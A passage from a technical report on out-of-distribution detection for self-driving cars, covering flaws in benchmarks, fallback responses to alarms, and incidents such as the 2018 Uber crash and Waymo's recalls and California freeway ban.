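Xia and colleagues tested this by changing the training images for another method, RPL. The new images used more varied objects, many of them from an image generator, and software adjusted each object's size, position and lighting to suit the street. With the number of objects held at 44,500, average precision rose from 66.7 to 71.0 on Fishyscapes validation images of real obstacles and from 59.4 to 63.9 on ComsAmy, but did not change on RoadAnomaly. The gains are consistent with this explanation, although the greater variety of objects may account for some of them.

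Runwal and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 46.7% on clips from a driving-test website. They note that the clips are scripted, so the rate may be even higher in natural driving.

Unusual objects are also far more common in most tests than on roads, which raises precision. In the FCDD test, 94% of the images showed damage. Anomalies cover 13.8% of the pixels in the RoadAnomaly21 test images but 0.12% in RoadObstacle21. A detector that scored pixels at random would have an average precision of about 13.8% on the first and 0.1% on the second, so scores on the two sets can't be compared directly.

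Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of normal inputs correctly accepted, avoids this dependence. Guessing would give 50%, and Runwal and colleagues report 54.7% on still images and 65.3% on video for the vision-language observer.

Genilotti and colleagues point out that every image in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contains an anomaly, so neither dataset can be used to measure how often a detector would raise an alarm on images without one.

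### Objects that the encoder saw in pre-training

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which certainly included deer, so researchers disagree about whether a deer is a fair test of novelty for a CLIP-based detector.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, treats overlap between what CLIP has learned and the test's unknown objects as leakage. CLIP may recognise a supposedly unknown object, which inflates the score, and the detector could then perform worse in use than the score suggests. The survey recommends testing on specialised data, such as pathology slides and satellite images, which is less likely to overlap with what CLIP has learned.

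*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) instead counts an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes in the task, whatever the encoder saw in pre-training. This definition suits a car well. If the object detector has no class for deer, the monitor should flag a deer, and a monitor that uses CLIP will benefit from CLIP's pre-training on the road as well as in the test.

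There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) uses pictures of office objects to compare a ResNet-50 encoder pre-trained on all of ImageNet with one pre-trained on ImageNet without the classes that would later count as unseen. For the unseen class "desk chair", desks and several kinds of chair were removed. The results differed only marginally, even though the second encoder also had less training data. However, the task was to discover new classes, which is related to raising alarms but different from it, and CLIP's training data are far broader than ImageNet. Keser and colleagues' results also suggest that the effect is small, since DINOv2 had seen some of the test datasets and still did worse than CLIP.

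Overlap can also lower a score if the data that define what is normal include the "unknown" class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a case from document classification in which memos were the unknown class, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data contained them. The AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. It rose to 0.911 after the researchers removed memos from both datasets and retrained the network. A classifier trained with the correct labels could separate memos from the other documents almost perfectly both times, so the information was present even when the detector scored memos as familiar. A driving team could make the same mistake by using deer as the unknown class without checking whether its "normal" recordings contain any.

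Pre-training overlap weakens the claim that a monitor will recognise any unknown object, because most test sets consist of things that people often photograph and describe. It does not undermine a narrower claim, such as that the monitor will recognise deer on the road. To support the broader claim, engineers should also test rare objects, such as unusual pieces of fallen cargo, and report those results separately.

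If the encoder was trained on the test images, the result is suspect, because the car will never encounter those exact images. Testing on recordings made after the encoder's training ended avoids this problem.

### Known objects among the unknown ones

In a widely used test for object detectors, researchers train a detector on BDD100K driving images or on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. They then run it on pictures from COCO and Open Images that are supposed to contain none of the classes it was trained on. Every box the detector draws on these pictures counts as a mistake that the monitor should flag.

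In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,852 Open Images pictures with another detector that recognises over 500 classes. They found known objects, including cars, in 104 of them. These objects accounted for 12.8% of the boxes the Pascal VOC detector drew and 13.8% of those the BDD100K detector drew. A monitor that correctly accepted a car in one of these pictures was marked as having missed an unknown object. These errors raised the measured miss rate by 9.9 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

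Such errors hurt the best monitors most. If a share $c$ of the supposedly unknown boxes contain known objects, and the monitor accepts 95% of known objects, then a true miss rate of $m$ appears as

$$(1 - c)\,m + 0.95\,c.$$

With $c = 0.13$, a true miss rate of 0% appears as 12%, one of 10% appears as 21%, and one of 80% appears as 82%.

The normal images had the opposite fault, as Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the 10,000 BDD100K test images contain an object from outside the known classes. If the object detector labels such an object as a car and the monitor flags it, the test counts a correct alarm as false. Keeping 95% of the "known" boxes then requires a more lenient threshold, which lets more unknown objects pass. Wu and colleagues' counts are approximate because they also come from an object detector.

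Wu and colleagues also removed known objects that looked unusual, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. This cut the miss rate of a nearest-neighbour monitor on Pascal VOC from 54% to 45%. They recommend reporting both figures. The higher figure is more relevant for a car, because strange-looking vehicles are part of normal traffic.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) shows how much the definition of a false alarm matters. Its monitor flagged 5.00% of the boxes that were supposed to contain known objects, and these flags were counted as false alarms. But in most of those boxes (4.73 of the 5.00 percentage points), the object detector had made an error, such as giving the wrong class or drawing a box around nothing. If the monitor's job is to catch the detector's errors, nearly all of these alarms were correct.

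Labelling errors can change which method appears to be better. *In or Out?* (2023) found that in some test sets for ImageNet detectors, more than half of the data contained known objects. *COSTARR* (2025) examined the images that made its own method score below a rival on the Places test set. All of them closely resembled ImageNet training pictures, so the method had lost points for recognising familiar content. The check covered only images that counted against the method, so it does not show how the two would rank on a fully corrected test.

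### High scores for objects that nobody found

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) also reports known objects in the same benchmark, including people in 106 images. A more serious problem for driving is that the benchmark, like the LiDAR tests described earlier, scores only the boxes that the object detector draws. A standard detector trained on BDD100K drew no boxes in 59% of the Open Images pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures, so those pictures had no effect on the AUROC.

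They removed the overlapping images and counted how many labelled unknown objects each method found. An object counted as found if a box overlapped it sufficiently and the monitor flagged that box as unknown. One method based on the detector's internal features had an AUROC of 0.977 on the cleaned Open Images images. Yet methods of this kind found only about 9% of the unknown objects on average, and methods based on the detector's outputs found about 3%.

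The high AUROC may also be partly due to differences between the datasets, because the known objects came from dashcam images and the unknown ones from general photographs.

For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, Montoya and colleagues split the unknown objects into "near" ones, such as a fox when dogs are a known class, and "far" ones. The methods found about 14% of the near objects and fewer of the far ones, because an object detector is more likely to draw a box around something that resembles a known class. It is also more likely to give that object a known label. A test should therefore report whether each unknown object was flagged as unknown, mistaken for a known object, or ignored.

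Counting objects has its own weakness, because a monitor gets no credit for correctly flagging an unlabelled object. The results also depend on the object detector's confidence threshold for drawing a box. Lowering that threshold would give the monitor more objects to check, but probably more false boxes as well.

### Unknown objects in bad weather

Most tests change either the weather or the objects, but a car may meet both changes at once, such as a deer in fog. The ComsAmy dataset contains 250 images of unusual objects in clear weather and 218 in rain, snow, fog, darkness and sandstorms. Xia and colleagues report results separately for the two groups, including the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged at 95% recall.

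| Method | Average precision, clear | Average precision, bad weather | False-alarm rate, clear | False-alarm rate, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9 | 19.3 | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4 | 21.3 | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4 | 49.7 | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly with Xia and colleagues' training | 72.9 | 52.3 | 31.5% | 54.1% |

Every method in the table did much worse in bad weather, where even the best flagged more than half of the normal pixels. Sandstorms, blizzards and rain were the hardest conditions, while night, frost and fog were easier. The new images were also hard in clear weather, with RPL's false-alarm rate at 43.6%, compared with 25.7% on RoadAnomaly. The images came from the internet and show different objects in different places, so weather may not explain the whole gap between the clear-weather and bad-weather results.

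*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) provides 52 real driving scenes for testing 3D perception, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The paper found that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems. Each condition has about ten scenes on average, so differences between conditions will be uncertain.

A more controlled test would record the same stretch of road four times, with and without a model deer in both clear weather and fog. A monitor that gives one score per frame and flags all fog would flag every foggy frame with the deer, even if it never detected the deer. Comparing the two foggy recordings would reveal this, as would checking whether the monitor marked the right part of the image.

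## Responding to an alarm, and what road incidents show

A detector can do well in every test and still leave the car in danger, because an alarm has no effect until the vehicle acts on it. The possible responses, called fallbacks, differ in how long they take and how much harm they do when the alarm is false.

### Six fallbacks at 60 mph

The table gives rough times for a car travelling at 27 m/s (about 60 mph). Gentle braking means 2 m/s² and hard braking 7 m/s². The times for pulling over and for remote help are loose estimates.

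| Fallback | Time needed | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 40 mph, braking gently | 4.5 s (101 m) | A short delay; faster traffic closes in from behind |
| Widen the gap to the car ahead from two seconds to three | About 14 s, driving 2 m/s slower | A short delay; other cars cut in |
| Switch to a simpler controller | About 0.1 s, plus the manoeuvre itself | A clumsier drive, perhaps with more stops |
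| Stop in the lane | 3.9 s (52 m) braking hard, 13.5 s (182 m) braking gently | A rear-end collision or a blocked road |
| Pull over and stop | 20 s or more, if the next lane is clear | A delay, and a risky return to traffic |
| Ask a remote person | Perhaps 10 to 30 s, with no upper limit if everyone is busy | Wasted staff time; a blocked road if the car waits in its lane |

These times start at the alarm, and a detector that accumulates evidence over many frames adds a delay of its own.

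Slowing down early makes every later option easier. A hard stop takes 23 metres from 40 mph, compared with 52 metres from 60 mph, and a person helping remotely has more time to answer. A system that responds by slowing down can also tolerate more false alarms than one that brakes hard.

A wider margin is appropriate around an object that the car has located but cannot identify, such as a deer at the roadside. On a narrow street, though, too wide a margin can leave the car stuck behind a parked van.

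A simpler controller might do no more than keep to the lane and brake for anything the LiDAR detects ahead. It helps only if it does not depend on the component that has failed. If fog has blocked the camera's view, a controller that uses the same camera is no safer than the original.

### When stopping is dangerous

On a freeway, the main danger to a stopped car is being hit from behind. A driver at 60 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 40 metres before braking and another 52 while braking hard. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, that driver will hit a car stopped in the lane at about 48 mph. Fog sets off the alarm and makes the most obvious response, stopping in the lane, more dangerous. Driving on slowly to an exit or a wide shoulder is usually better, as long as the car can still detect what is ahead.

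At a fire, a car must stop before it reaches a hose on the road, but not where fire engines need to go. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled robotaxis from Alphabet's company Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, according to the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*). California now lets emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*), and a car that can only stop and wait could not comply.

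In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that some stops should not count as a "minimal risk condition", the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. He wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. On the standard's scale of automation, a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without relying on a person. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane while awaiting remote help, where a human driver would not.

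### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
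|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (unknown) | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

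The system detected her in time but never labelled her a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her movement history, so it treated her as a new, stationary object.

Uber's software had a label for unknown objects, "other", but it treated anything with that label as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. An OOD detector that flagged the pedestrian as unknown would have added little, because the software had already labelled her "other" several times without slowing the car.

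When the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back the brakes, without warning the human operator, while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this step out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Here it could not, so the system sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

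Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres away when suppression began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would alone have kept it above 30 mph. Earlier, at the first detection, the car was about 108 metres away, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in 98 metres. Slowing slightly whenever the label of an object near the lane kept changing would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, but the NTSB does not report how often such objects appeared on ordinary drives.

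According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. After the crash, Uber made both systems available again, began keeping an object's movement history when its label changed, and allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

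In July 2026, TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026) described a patent application from Amazon, which owns the robotaxi company Zoox. The application aims to make a driving system flag objects it has never encountered before instead of guessing what they are. It does not show that any Zoox car works this way. The Uber crash suggests that flagging an unknown object is of little use unless the planner treats it as something that might move.

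### Needless braking

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since unexpected braking also causes crashes. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking with driver assistance switched on. In May 2024 it opened another after motorcyclists rear-ended two Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled the software the following year. Robotaxi passengers still report sudden stops, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026).

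Complaints do not show why a car braked. The trigger could be an unfamiliar object, a shadow, a radar reflection or an ordinary planning error. An OOD detector might have prevented some of these events and caused others. Complaints also do not show how often such braking happens, because many drivers never file a complaint.

The harm from hard braking depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a car follows one second behind another at 60 mph, a gap of 27 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes hard to a standstill, the gap is about 13 metres too short and the cars collide. If it brakes equally hard for only one second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by only about 10 metres. A car could therefore start braking and check the hazard as it slows, whereas Uber's system checked before braking. One second of braking would cut the car's speed by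 about 16 mph, which would help greatly if the hazard were real, and the jolt from a false alarm would be survivable.

### School buses and a flooded road

Two of Waymo's recalls concern hazards that the cars had detected. In the first, cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing lights set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. The system wrongly classified the car as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved to get out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

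A novelty detector on the camera would probably not have raised an alarm, because nothing about the bus was unfamiliar. The action check that Adejumo and colleagues tested would have been more likely to raise one, but it is so slow that the car would have been well past the bus before the check finished.

Waymo finished installing the corrected software in November 2025, but the problem persisted. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

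At least one later case had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

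The car had chosen the right fallback, but the person answering made a mistake. Because the wrong "no" put children at risk, and a wrong "yes" would have caused only a short wait, an operator could reasonably require a second opinion before any answer that allows a car to leave a safe position.

The flooded-road recall involved too mild a response to a detected hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as one in which the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 systems.

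Slowing is a good first step when the car needs time to learn more, but the car has to stop if the doubt remains. Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain and left the cars' response unchanged. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

### Closed freeway lanes

The clearest official record of cars failing to recognise hazards comes from construction closures. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It states that the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction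 zone.

Those two causes call for different repairs. Better recognition would help with the second, but the first is partly a needless or badly prioritized reaction, in which the car moved into one hazard while avoiding another. Waymo's remedy addressed both causes, made the car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in a construction zone, and gave remote staff more ability to help. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

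The incursions continued on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Patrol cars holding back traffic are a contextual anomaly, like the stop sign on a billboard.

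California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into work zones despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Potter reports that, before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The requirement to respond matters because detection alone would not have been enough at the flooded road.

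On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. That failure may have more to do with retaining an instruction than with recognising one.

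Accounts differ on whether Waymo's latest software change helped. Citing the recall report, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, that the software was updated on 6 November, and that there was another entry, by three cars, a few days later. The DMV dates an entry by three cars to 5 November. If both accounts describe the same event, it came before the update. If they describe separate events, the update failed within days.

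### Too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to congestion. More than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA.

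A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 12 agents serve 1,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 24 requests a minute. If each car drives for an hour between requests, about 17 requests arrive each minute and the agents keep up. If dark traffic signals cut that hour to ten minutes, the agents can still release only 24 cars a minute. Each drives for ten minutes before it needs help again, so only about 240 cars are moving at any time. The other 760 are stopped, and each stop lasts about 32 minutes.

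The same arithmetic applies to alarms from an OOD detector. Fog or a power cut affects a whole fleet at once, so staffing based on the average number of requests will be too low when help matters most. If each car raised one false alarm in ten hours of driving, a fleet of 4,488 cars would send about 450 needless requests an hour with every car on the road.

Smith suggests that poor management of the queue can make delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered mattered, and a system that treats each car separately cannot identify which one to free first. He also raises the possibility that a power cut could take down mobile networks and stop all requests from getting through. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George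 Mason University sees the episode as a reason to regulate how companies use remote help.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests. It gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is sensible if most of the confirmations were unnecessary, but it removes a check for when the car is wrong. Waymo has not published how often agents overruled the cars. According to SFCTA, it declined at the hearing to disclose how many remote operators it has per car.

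### Incident records and crash rates

Companies seldom publish how their novelty detectors perform. The three Waymo recall reports filed between December 2025 and July 2026 describe what the whole vehicle did and mention no novelty score or alarm threshold. An outsider can tell that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise a closure, but not whether a detector missed it, whether a detector raised an alarm that the planner did not act on, or whether the cars had a detector at all. The Uber investigation is much more informative because the NTSB obtained the car's internal labels and predictions for each moment.

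The incidents are also weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars crash. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Potter repeats both figures as Waymo's claims. The 82% figure covers Waymo's "rider-only" miles, with no human at the wheel. Most of the events described above would not affect it, because passing a school bus, entering a closed lane or blocking an ambulance rarely causes an injury crash. Exceptions include a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school. Both federal agencies are investigating it.

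A low injury rate does not show that the cars handle novelty well. Many human crashes result from distraction, alcohol or tiredness on ordinary roads. A car that avoids these crashes could have a far better record than human drivers while still doing worse than they do at a flooded road or a line of cones. Testing for this would require knowing how many closures, floods and school buses the cars met, as well as how many they mishandled. The recall reports give only the number mishandled, and only for the cases that Waymo knows about.
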